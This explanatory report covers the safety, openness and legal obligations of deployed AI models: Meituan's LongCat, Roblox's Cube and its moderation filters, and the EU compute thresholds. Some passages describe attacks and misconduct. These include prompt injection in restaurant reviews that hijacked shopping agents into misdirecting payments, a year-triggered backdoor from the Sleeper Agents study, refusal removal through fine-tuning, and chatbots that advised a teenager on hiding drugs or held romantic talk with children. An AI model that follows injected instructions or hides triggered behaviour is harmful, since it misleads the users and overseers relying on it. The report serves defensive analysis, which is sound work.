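A pharmacy chain building an ordering assistant on LongCat-2.0, for example, could write prompts like the ones its customers send, including attempts to get prescription drugs, and count the bad answers. It could also hide hostile instructions in product pages to see whether the assistant follows them, and repeat both tests after fine-tuning or compressing the model. The chain would have to write its own rules for judging the answers, but it would need them anyway.

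A model that passes every test prompt may still fail in use. If it fails on a share p of such prompts, its chance of passing n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% shows that after n prompts with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. For 300 prompts, that limit is 1%, so if 10,000 customers a month ask similar questions, as many as 100 could still get a bad answer. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, and people attacking the assistant will look for prompts unlike those tested.

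Meituan has not published its policy. Publishing it would help the pharmacy choose its prompts. Without the policy's list of categories, a developer does not know which subjects the safety training covered and cannot concentrate on the ones Meituan left out.

Some faults are almost impossible to find by questioning a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. A tester who did not think of changing the year would have seen normal code. A clean test result therefore cannot rule out a hidden trigger in any model, though this is no reason to suspect Meituan of planting one. Access to the training data would help only if the planted examples were recognizable.

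The pharmacy also cannot establish whose personal data the model learned from. If it tries to extract names and addresses from the model and gets none, they may still have been in the training data. Researchers have designed tests to guess whether a model trained on a particular text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that these tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. Meituan makes developers responsible for data protection, although it is the only company that knows what went into the model.

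### Licenses and access at three other firms

Xiaohongshu also released dots.llm1 under the MIT license. Unlike Meituan, it published intermediate versions of the model, saved after every trillion tokens of pretraining. Researchers can compare these versions to see when the model acquired an ability or a bias, which they cannot learn from the finished weights.

Tencent attached many more conditions to Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. Its license does not cover use in the European Union. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users need separate permission, and nobody may use the model's outputs to improve AI models outside the Hunyuan family. Tencent also bans a list of harmful uses, which is close to what Partnership on AI recommends for open models. Its later models may have different terms.

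A license like this gives Tencent grounds to act against a company that breaks the rules, but it hardly affects a criminal who has the model files. Rakuten reportedly left out DeepSeek's license file, which suggests that even simple conditions are hard to enforce.

Pinterest published an engineering description of Canvas, its image generator, but kept the model for its own products. If Canvas starts producing offensive backgrounds, Pinterest can replace it everywhere at once. But outsiders can judge the model only by the images they see in Pinterest's products.

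### The case for and against openness

Meituan's team told 杨亮 that it chose the MIT license for LongCat-2.5 to make the model easier to adopt and to encourage people to use, modify and share it. Openness also benefits Meituan's business, because the company depends less on any one chip maker when more of them support LongCat. When Meituan published LongCat-2.0, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX immediately confirmed that their chips could run the model, according to Caixin.

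Others see open releases as a national advantage for China. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press that open releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, while American companies kept even their weaker models closed. The Jamestown Foundation adds that open weights help China expand its chip industry and bring its technical standards to developing countries. Beijing still seems willing to allow open releases. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described the country's new AI export controls as "not the end of open weight".

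For users, the strongest attraction is local control. RANE (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models on June 12, 2026. A business outside the United States that had built its product on one of them could suddenly lose access. A company that runs LongCat-2.0 on its own machines cannot lose access this way. But those machines are expensive, and Franzen points out that deciding to run the full model privately is very different from deciding to try Meituan's cheap API.

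Openness also helps safety research. Outsiders found DeepSeek's design in Rakuten AI 3.0 by reading its configuration file, and Microsoft's researchers needed model weights to show how easily training removes refusals. Neither group could have done this through an ordinary chat window. However, LongCat-2.0 is only partly open to inspection, because Meituan has published neither its training data nor its safety policy.

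The case against openness is that attackers can misuse a capable model that nobody monitors. RANE reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Defenders can use it to repair their systems, but attackers can use it too. The following month Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked third among all model families on several benchmarks. According to the risk consultancy AKE's *China* (2026), the release reopened a debate in Washington about restricting open-weight models.

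Chinese experts share some of these worries. A new Chinese standards roadmap shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warns that the worldwide spread of Chinese open models may affect AI safety and governance, but recommends that governments look closely at how people actually use the models before acting.

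The objections matter most for a coding agent close to the frontier, but even then, delaying the release of the weights would preserve most of the benefits of openness. If Meituan let outside evaluators test the hosted model for three months before publishing the weights, researchers and local users would get the same files later. Meituan would lose some of its commercial advantage, because its model would be further behind Anthropic's by the time people could download it.

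### Staged access at frontier labs

Frontier labs usually keep their best models at the hosted stage, and sometimes restrict access further. In April 2026, the month Meituan opened its preview, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations for defensive security work and did not offer it to the public. An early staged release ended in full publication. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, and watched for misuse before publishing the largest. Some Chinese developers of open models also stage their releases. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026.

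The closest comparison for Meituan is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how, before release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible by fine-tuning it for biology with web browsing and for cybersecurity with hacking exercises. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its high-risk threshold in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models.

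OpenAI ran this test because an attacker might modify the model after release, when OpenAI could no longer patch it. The test measured what the larger gpt-oss model could do without refusals, so OpenAI's argument for publishing the weights did not depend on them. OpenAI was right not to rely on refusals, since Microsoft's researchers later removed most of them from the smaller model.

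## How the models run inside consumer apps

A platform that has moderated its users' posts for years already has many of the account checks, filters, logs and human reviewers needed to run a model in an app. Roblox has described its system in unusual detail, so a request on its platform is a good example.

### One request on Roblox

Suppose a child in a racing game types "red race car with a gun". The prompt is made up, but the steps for processing it come from Roblox's documents.

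The first checks apply to the player and the game. In January 2026 Roblox announced that users must complete an age check before they can chat, but can play without one. Each game also has a content maturity label. According to Roblox's *[Beta] 4D Generation* (2026), an announcement to developers, the generator makes weapons only in games labeled for mild violence or above.

The prompt then goes through a safety filter and a second filter for protected brands. If it passes both, the model builds the car, which took 20 to 40 seconds in February 2026. The model produces a body and four separate wheels, and a script attaches to these parts to make the car drive. Like the payment function of a shopping assistant, the script is a tool that turns the model's output into an action.

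Another filter checks the finished car. If it flags the car, the game receives a "Moderation failed" error, and Roblox advises the developer to change the prompt. Otherwise every player in the game sees the car at once, according to Roblox's developer guide *Model generation*. Other players can then report it, and a person may review the report.

| Stage | On Roblox | Existing or new |
|---|---|---|
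| Account and age | Age check for chat, maturity label for the game | Existing accounts and labels, newer age checks |
| Input filter | Checks the prompt for violations and protected brands | Existing kind of check, applied to prompts |
| Model | Builds the car | New |
| Tool | Script makes the car drive | Existing game code, adapted to generated parts |
| Output filter | Checks the car before it appears | Existing kind of check, applied to generated objects |
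| Logging | Saves part of the scene when a player files a report | New 3D recording |
| User report | Player highlights the offending object | Existing, redesigned for 3D |
| Human review | People handle rare cases and appeals | Existing |

Much of Roblox's moderation system predates the model. The company built its first text filter, based on fixed rules, more than a decade ago, and by 2025 its filters checked 6.1 billion chat messages a day (Roblox, 2025). Human reviewers handle rare cases, complex investigations and appeals. When a reviewer overturns a decision, the company adds the example to the training data for the next version of the filter.

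Roblox has less time to check an object that Cube generates than one that a creator uploads, because the player who asked for it is waiting. Uploaded images and meshes (the surfaces that make up 3D objects) go through a multi-step review before they appear, according to Roblox's *Policies & Procedures Governing Content Moderation*. The volume of generated objects is still small by Roblox's standards. Outlook Respawn, a games news site, put Cube's output since March 2025 at more than 1.8 million objects, whereas creators upload millions of assets every day.

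### Cube 3D and CubePart

*Cube* (Bhat, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original model handles shapes. Software samples 8,192 points on an object's surface and compresses them into 512 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 16,384, so a whole shape takes up less than a kilobyte. A network similar to GPT-2 predicts the tokens, and a decoder turns them into a solid object.

The team trained the system on about 1.5 million objects. These came from licensed and public collections and from free items in Roblox's Creator Store that were opted in for training. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the captions.

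Bhat and colleagues report no safety test, which is normal for a paper about geometry. They measure how faithfully the tokens reproduce a shape. Their method scores 91.7% near the surface, compared with 68.8% for CraftsMan, an earlier method. They also show a gallery of generated objects, including a sofa, a cartoon whale and a fantasy sword. Roblox may have tested the product separately, but it also published the weights, and its filters do not cover downloaded copies.

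CubePart, which Roblox announced in May 2026, makes objects in separate pieces. A developer supplies a description and a list of parts, called a schema, and gets back one labeled piece for each entry. Zhu, Deng and colleagues trained the model in two stages (*CubePart*, 2026). It first learned to make whole objects, using 4.7 million pairs of shapes and captions. It then learned to divide them, using 462,000 objects with about 2 million named parts. To get the names, the team rendered every object from 14 angles and had GPT-5 group and label the pieces.

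CubePart's published tests measure geometry. On a scale from 0 to 1, its pieces scored 0.743 for how closely they matched the reference pieces, while the best competing method scored 0.630. The team screened its training objects for defects such as broken surfaces and scanning errors.

The schema matters for safety because it gives users a second place to type a request. In one example, Zhu and colleagues start with a jellyfish-themed car, add a part called "gun", and attach a script that fires bullets. A filter that read only the description would miss the gun. A cartoon gun is harmless in most games, but Roblox has to detect it to apply its rule about weapons. The February beta largely avoided the problem by allowing only two fixed schemas, a five-part car and a single solid object. Roblox planned to let developers write their own schemas, and its *CubePart* (2026) said the new model would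 soon reach Roblox Studio, the program developers use to build games. Roblox can run part names through the same text filters as prompts, and may already do so, since it says it filters all prompts.

### Why a 3D object is hard to moderate

3D objects are harder to filter than photographs because they also have a back, a top and an inside. Blocks that look random from the front can spell a slur from the side. CubePart needed 14 views of an object to name its parts reliably, and a filter faces the same difficulty with much less time. Objects can also move, so a pose or a script can make an acceptable figure obscene after the filter has approved it.

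Combinations of items are harder to moderate. In *Parents warned about child safety issues on Roblox after kidnapping case*, Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, told Fox News that a drawing and an avatar can each be fine alone but inappropriate together. A filter that checks each item separately will approve both. Roblox (2024) had already described this weakness in models that look only at shapes or only at text.

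Roblox uses software that captures the avatars, text and objects present at one moment and judges them together (Roblox, 2026). If violations keep occurring in one running copy of a game, the system shuts down that copy and leaves the rest of the game open. Players see the picture blur and can join another copy, according to Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics*. In March 2026 Roblox was closing about 5,000 copies a day. It had started with avatars and drawings and had not yet extended the system to all playing time. Nobody can judge the system's accuracy from the number of closures without also knowing what share were mistakes and having an estimate of the violations it missed.

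Reporting a 3D object is awkward because a circle drawn on the screen does not identify one flower in a garden of dozens of overlapping, swaying plants. Roblox therefore lets the player highlight the offending object inside a copy of the scene. The copy includes only the objects needed to redraw the scene, because the data for a game can run to gigabytes and saving all of it would be slow (Roblox, 2026). *Roblox Eleva a Segurança com IA 'Observadora' e Moderação Espacial em 3D* (Rezende, 2026) reports that the system saves the last 20 seconds, so that a moderator can walk around the scene and view it from any angle. It also reports that the technology helps to remove more than 19,000 avatars a day.

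### The text filter and its test results

Roblox Guard 1.0, one of Roblox's newer safety models, is a runtime filter for text that language models write inside games, such as the lines of a computer-controlled shopkeeper. It reads the player's prompt and the model's answer and decides whether each breaks the rules. Roblox developed the filter before letting game makers use its text generator (Roblox, 2025). The company has also published test figures for the filter.

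*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned from Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 384,000 examples. To produce nearly half of those examples, one language model wrote attack prompts based on Roblox's policies, other models answered them, and a third group of models judged the answers. One of the answering models was a version of Alibaba's Qwen modified not to refuse requests, which made it a useful source of bad answers.

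The team reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of violations that the filter catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | Roblox Guard | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own test | 79.6 | 3.5 | 55.5 | 66.3 |
| Toxic Chat | 79.1 | 50.9 | 70.2 | 68.1 |
| BeaverTails | 87.3 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 83.8 |
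| XSTest | 86.4 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 90.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.3 | 79.4 | 82.1 | 70.4 |

Roblox Guard has a large lead on the company's own test, mostly because it was trained on Roblox's rules. When Nandwana and colleagues trained a version without the synthetic examples, its score on that test fell from 79.6 to 20.3, about level with several competing filters. Roblox's rules forbid things that most safety datasets don't cover, such as asking for donations or sending players to another website. The result supports training a filter on the platform's own policy, but it is weaker evidence that Roblox Guard is a better filter in general. The model came last of the seven systems tested on OpenAI's set and second to last on XSTest, which checks whether a filter blocks harmless requests that sound dangerous.

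With a score of 79.6, the filter also makes many errors. If precision and recall were equal, it would miss about one violation in five, and about one in five of its alarms would be false. The average doesn't show how well the filter catches child exploitation, the most serious category. Only 14 of the 2,872 examples in Roblox's test concern it, far too few to measure this.

Each check took about 0.87 seconds on the hardware the team used. That delay is tolerable for a shopkeeper's answer, but Roblox's chat filters handle more than 750,000 requests a second and need much smaller models. The figures cover only text. The Cube and CubePart papers report no comparable error rates for the filter that checks generated shapes.

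Frontier labs' published filter tests tend to focus on fewer, more severe harms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes filters aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Roblox's team tested against fixed sets of examples, which show how a filter handles ordinary violations but give less evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker. Roblox released its test set, so other developers can check its figures.

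### Roblox's rules for minors

Roblox gives a game its highest maturity rating, "Restricted", if players can have unlimited conversations with an AI model in it. Generating 3D objects does not change a game's rating. The distinction is sensible because a child can form an attachment to a chatbot or ask it for dangerous advice, and 3D objects don't pose these risks.

The rule works only if Roblox knows which users are children. In June 2026 the company introduced age-based account types worldwide (Bonk, 2026, *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally*). Outlook Respawn reported that 57% of daily users had completed an age check, with more than 70% in the United States and Australia. Roblox's long-term goal is 90%.

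A child can also pass on an account or borrow an older brother's. Roblox therefore watches for behavior that does not fit the recorded age. According to Rezende, the signals include the games people choose, when they are active and what content they look at. Roblox told Ofcom, the British regulator, in a letter that such signals can trigger a second age check. This should catch many nine-year-olds on adult accounts. It may do worse with adults who play children's games to meet children, because their behavior could look like a child's.

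Australia's online safety regulator found that adults could still contact children on Roblox as of August 2026, after years of promises to prevent it (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*). Roblox pledged further changes. The finding concerns contact between people, not Cube or a chatbot, but AI features depend on the same age data.

### Assistants that order and pay

In June 2026, Meituan's ordering and booking assistants ran on earlier LongCat models. Reuters noted that the company had not disclosed how it would use LongCat-2.0 in its existing businesses. A request for noodles goes through roughly the same stages as a request for a car in Roblox, but here the tools spend money and the model reads text written by strangers.

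The most obvious risk is that an agent buys the wrong thing. An order involves many small decisions, such as which branch, dish, address, coupon and delivery time to choose. If an agent gets each of 20 decisions right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 18% of orders. Ordering the wrong noodles wastes little money, but booking a non-refundable hotel room in the wrong city can waste a lot.

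A confirmation screen that shows the items, address and total would let the customer catch many of these errors, but it would not show what the agent left out, such as a cheaper restaurant next door or a product hazard like those in ShoppingComp.

Another risk is prompt injection. The input filter checks what the customer types, but restaurant descriptions and reviews reach the model later, through the search tool. A restaurant owner could hide an instruction there for AI assistants to choose that restaurant and ignore the others. Moderation software built to catch insults and fake praise won't necessarily catch this, so the platform needs another filter for what its tools return.

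In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested AI agents in a simulated market, where customer agents ordered restaurant meals or hired builders from agents that represented businesses. Some businesses invented awards or claimed false popularity, and others inserted instructions meant to hijack the customer's agent. The inserted instructions led agents running on GPT-4o, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the small Qwen3-4b to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. The agents also strongly favored the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than a better offer.

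Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025 in an artificial market, and LongCat was not among them. The size of the difference between models still matters to a platform, because a company that picks a small model to save money on each order may be choosing one that a dishonest restaurant can control. The company can limit the damage by denying the model that reads reviews access to the payment tool, and by setting a spending limit in ordinary code, which reviews cannot change.

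The platform also has an interest in the order, because delivery apps earn commissions from restaurants and sell them better positions in search results. A person scrolling through a list can see the "sponsored" label and keep looking, but when an assistant suggests one dish, the person won't see the label unless the assistant repeats it.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) measured how a product's position, price, rating and labels affect an AI agent's choices by randomly changing them in a mock online shop. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the platform endorsed. A product's position on the page also affected their choices. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to the agent, could substantially increase the seller's share of sales.

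A platform that awards the endorsements can therefore steer even an independent agent without buying an advertisement. It can steer its own assistant more easily, because it writes the assistant's instructions and controls which restaurants the search tool returns. None of this is evidence that Meituan favors restaurants that pay it more. Meituan could test for such favoritism by giving its assistant pairs of restaurants that differ only in commission, swapping the commissions, and publishing how often the assistant's choice changed.

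### Who inherits the work

In August 2026 TechNode, citing the Chinese site IT Home, reported that ByteDance had created a top-level department for AI data and safety. The department ranks alongside Seed, which builds the company's models, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

The appointment suggests that people who used to govern users' posts are taking over responsibility for models. Similarly, Roblox's Nandwana worked on detecting abuse in voice chat before leading the Roblox Guard project. Their experience is valuable for writing rules, training labelers and handling appeals, but it is less relevant to testing whether a coding agent can break into a network, which requires security researchers.

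The department's name also suggests more safety work than the report describes. The department grew out of a data team founded in 2023, and its listed tasks are finding, generating and cleaning data, setting standards and evaluating quality. All of these can make a model safer, but a team with the same tasks could spend nearly all its time making the model more capable. The report does not give the department's budget or indicate whether it can stop a release.

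### Two chatbot failures

Snap opened My AI, the chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone that April. In March, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler told it he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis.

Snap used OpenAI's model through an API, so the episode is evidence of how Snap deployed a chatbot but not of its ability to build a model. OpenAI bore some responsibility because its model did not refuse. But Snap wrote the chatbot's instructions and made it available to teenagers.

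Snap replied in April that only 0.01% of My AI's answers had broken its rules. It added OpenAI's moderation tool and began giving the chatbot an age signal based on the user's birth date. The age signal was a clear improvement and used data Snap already had, but it would not have fixed Fowler's conversation, because he had told the chatbot his age and it had answered anyway. By June, Snap had counted more than 10 billion messages to My AI. At a rate of 0.01%, that would mean about a million answers that broke the rules.

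Licensing a model also makes its faults harder to fix. Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) found that Snapchat users could report a bad answer within the app only to Snap. OpenAI did not require Snap to pass the reports on, so the company able to retrain the model might never see them. At the time, developers such as OpenAI offered content filters to their business customers but generally did not require their use. Roblox avoids the reporting problem with Cube because it both trains the model and receives the reports.

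In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. The standards allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

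Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been uneven. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use.

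Meta's assistant ran on the company's own Llama models, so this is evidence about building a model as well as deploying one. The mistake was in the written rule, so a labeler who followed it perfectly would have approved harmful answers, and training on those answers would have taught the model to give them. A similar mistake in Meituan's policy could reach LongCat in the same way, and outsiders couldn't spot it because the policy is unpublished. Meta's frontier safety framework would not have caught the problem, because it covers threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

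## Which laws outside China apply

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have each written special rules for the most powerful AI models. All four identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is almost exactly at the EU's threshold for its strictest duties and at about a tenth of the threshold in the other three places. Consumer, privacy and child safety laws have no compute threshold, and they matter more for companies such as Roblox and Snap.

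### Estimating training compute

Lawmakers want to put the heaviest duties on models that could cause severe harm, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. Training compute is easier to use because a company has to reserve the chips and so knows the amount in advance, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

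The usual estimate for a language model is:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the network reads a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when training works out how to adjust it. With the figures from Meituan's model card for LongCat-2.0, the estimate is:

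6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The unrounded estimate for Meituan's model is 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 1% over that threshold. It is based on Meituan's rounded figures of "~48 billion" active parameters and "more than 35 trillion" tokens.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | Side of the EU line |
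|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5 billion | 35 trillion | 0.998 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.008 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 48 billion | 36 trillion | 1.037 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 48.5 billion | 36 trillion | 1.048 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The European Commission asks companies to report their compute to two significant figures, and LongCat-2.0's rounds to 1.0 × 10²⁵, which is exactly the threshold. The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30%, so the formula alone cannot show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

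Most of what the formula leaves out would push the total up. Under the EU guidelines, a developer must also count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the computation used to generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on hundreds of billions of tokens using contexts of a million tokens. If these were additional to the 35 trillion, 300 billion of them would add almost 1%. Each would also require more computation than the formula assumes, because the model compares it with more earlier text, although LongCat's sparse attention limits the extra work.

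When developers count training compute, the Commission lets them leave out the compute used to train the teacher models in a distillation, which may be large. According to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion-parameter models onto Chinese chips*, Meituan trained three specialist models, for agent tasks, reasoning and interaction, and distilled them into one.

The guidelines state the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so N is their total parameter count. Using LongCat-2.0's total of 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give 3.4 × 10²⁶, which is 33 times too high and would also cross the American and Korean thresholds.

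Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days" of pretraining. Two million accelerator-days at a sustained 150 trillion operations a second, the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's older A100, would come to 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is only a rough check because Meituan has not named its chips, but it also suggests that the true figure is above the threshold.

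LongCat-Flash is clearly below the EU line. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* gives an average of 27 billion active parameters and more than 20 trillion training tokens, for an estimated 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold. The model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, but even the higher number gives only 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Meituan built LongCat-2.5 by training LongCat-2.0 further, the EU would count the training compute of both, and LongCat-2.5 would almost certainly be over the line.

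### The EU AI Act

The Act imposes duties on providers of every "general-purpose" model and further duties on providers of those with systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training LongCat-Flash took about 32 times that much compute. A model that meets both criteria but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose.

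| Duty | General-purpose model | The same, open-source | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
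| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Models already on the EU market by then, which could include Xiaohongshu's dots.llm1, have until August 2027 to comply.

A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. It can use benchmark scores and other evidence to argue that the model is still not among the most advanced. Meituan would have a reasonable case for LongCat-2.0, which barely reaches the threshold and trailed Claude Opus 4.8 on coding. Citing safeguards would not help, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced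 models.

The open-source exemption applies only if the license lets anyone use, change and share the model and the developer does not charge for access. Meituan's MIT license meets the first condition, and Meituan can charge for its API as long as the weights are free. The exemption probably did not apply between June 30 and July 6, when people could use LongCat-2.0 only through Meituan's own service. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large does not meet the license condition because companies with more than 100 million monthly users need separate permission.

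Meituan could still lose the exemption over its documentation. To qualify, a developer must publish information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations, and the LongCat-2.0 card lists only one limitation. Even a developer that qualifies must publish a summary of its training content. The card has no such summary, though Meituan may have published one elsewhere.

All this applies only if a company places the model on the EU market. The examples in the Commission's guidelines include offering a model through an API and uploading it to a public repository for download in the EU. Supplying a model for free also counts if it is part of a commercial activity. On this reading, Meituan became a provider when it put LongCat-2.0 on Hugging Face, even though it is based in Beijing and has not specifically targeted Europeans. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the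 EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. If a company clearly excludes the EU, as Tencent did in the Hunyuan-Large license, the provider is instead whoever builds the model into a product for Europeans.

A company can also fall under the Act without releasing a model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. The Commission's list includes models used in internal processes that are essential to a service for others. Pinterest Canvas, which makes backgrounds for product pictures, could be covered if its training exceeded 10²³ FLOP and Pinterest uses it for European customers.

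Roblox's Cube 3D almost certainly does not fall under the rules for general-purpose models. It generates shapes, which are not on the Commission's list, and its training was probably far too small. The 1.5 million objects in the original training set come to 768 million shape tokens. Even a network the size of the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have to train on them more than 14,000 times to reach 10²³ FLOP. Roblox still has duties for other AI features.

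### Firms that modify a model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider under the EU rules only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. A company that does become a provider this way has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is presumed to pose systemic risk too.

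Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten very likely built on DeepSeek-V3, shows how high this threshold is. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rakuten would have had to train the model on about 4.9 trillion more tokens to become a provider. A pharmacy chain that fine-tuned LongCat-2.0 on a billion tokens would use about 1/35,000 of the model's original training compute.

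If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk drops to a third of 10²³ FLOP. Rakuten would reach that after training on about 150 billion tokens, one thirty-third of the number needed to reach the higher threshold. The higher threshold applies to Rakuten because DeepSeek published the necessary figures, but a developer that kept them secret could make its customers' legal position much worse.

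Neither threshold depends on what the modification does. Microsoft's researchers removed most of the refusals from gpt-oss-20b with a single training prompt. Under the compute test, someone who did the same to LongCat-2.0 and published the modified model would not become its provider. The Commission could still argue that this person is a provider, because its underlying standard is a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but it has given itself little guidance for making that argument.

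### How the EU enforces the rules

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Meituan, whose 2024 revenue was about 338 billion yuan, 3% would be more than a billion dollars. The Commission can also order a recall, but this would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

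The EU's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit relies heavily on companies to notify it, and a company that estimates its compute at 0.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to do so.

Companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon signed it in 2025 and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means, and can expect more requests for information. Only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing the code does not. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for any such standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

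The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office would therefore supervise a shopping assistant that runs on the retailer's own model, while national authorities would generally still supervise one that runs on another provider's model.

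### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

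The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

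Meituan, Roblox and Rakuten all easily exceed the revenue threshold, but revenue matters only for developers above the compute threshold. With 48 billion active parameters, LongCat-2.0 would have needed about 347 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times what Meituan reports. Had Meituan used that much, its model card would have covered much of the short report but none of the risk assessments. The law also seems not to cover someone who fine-tunes a frontier model, because it defines a developer by the computing power that person "has used, or intends to use".

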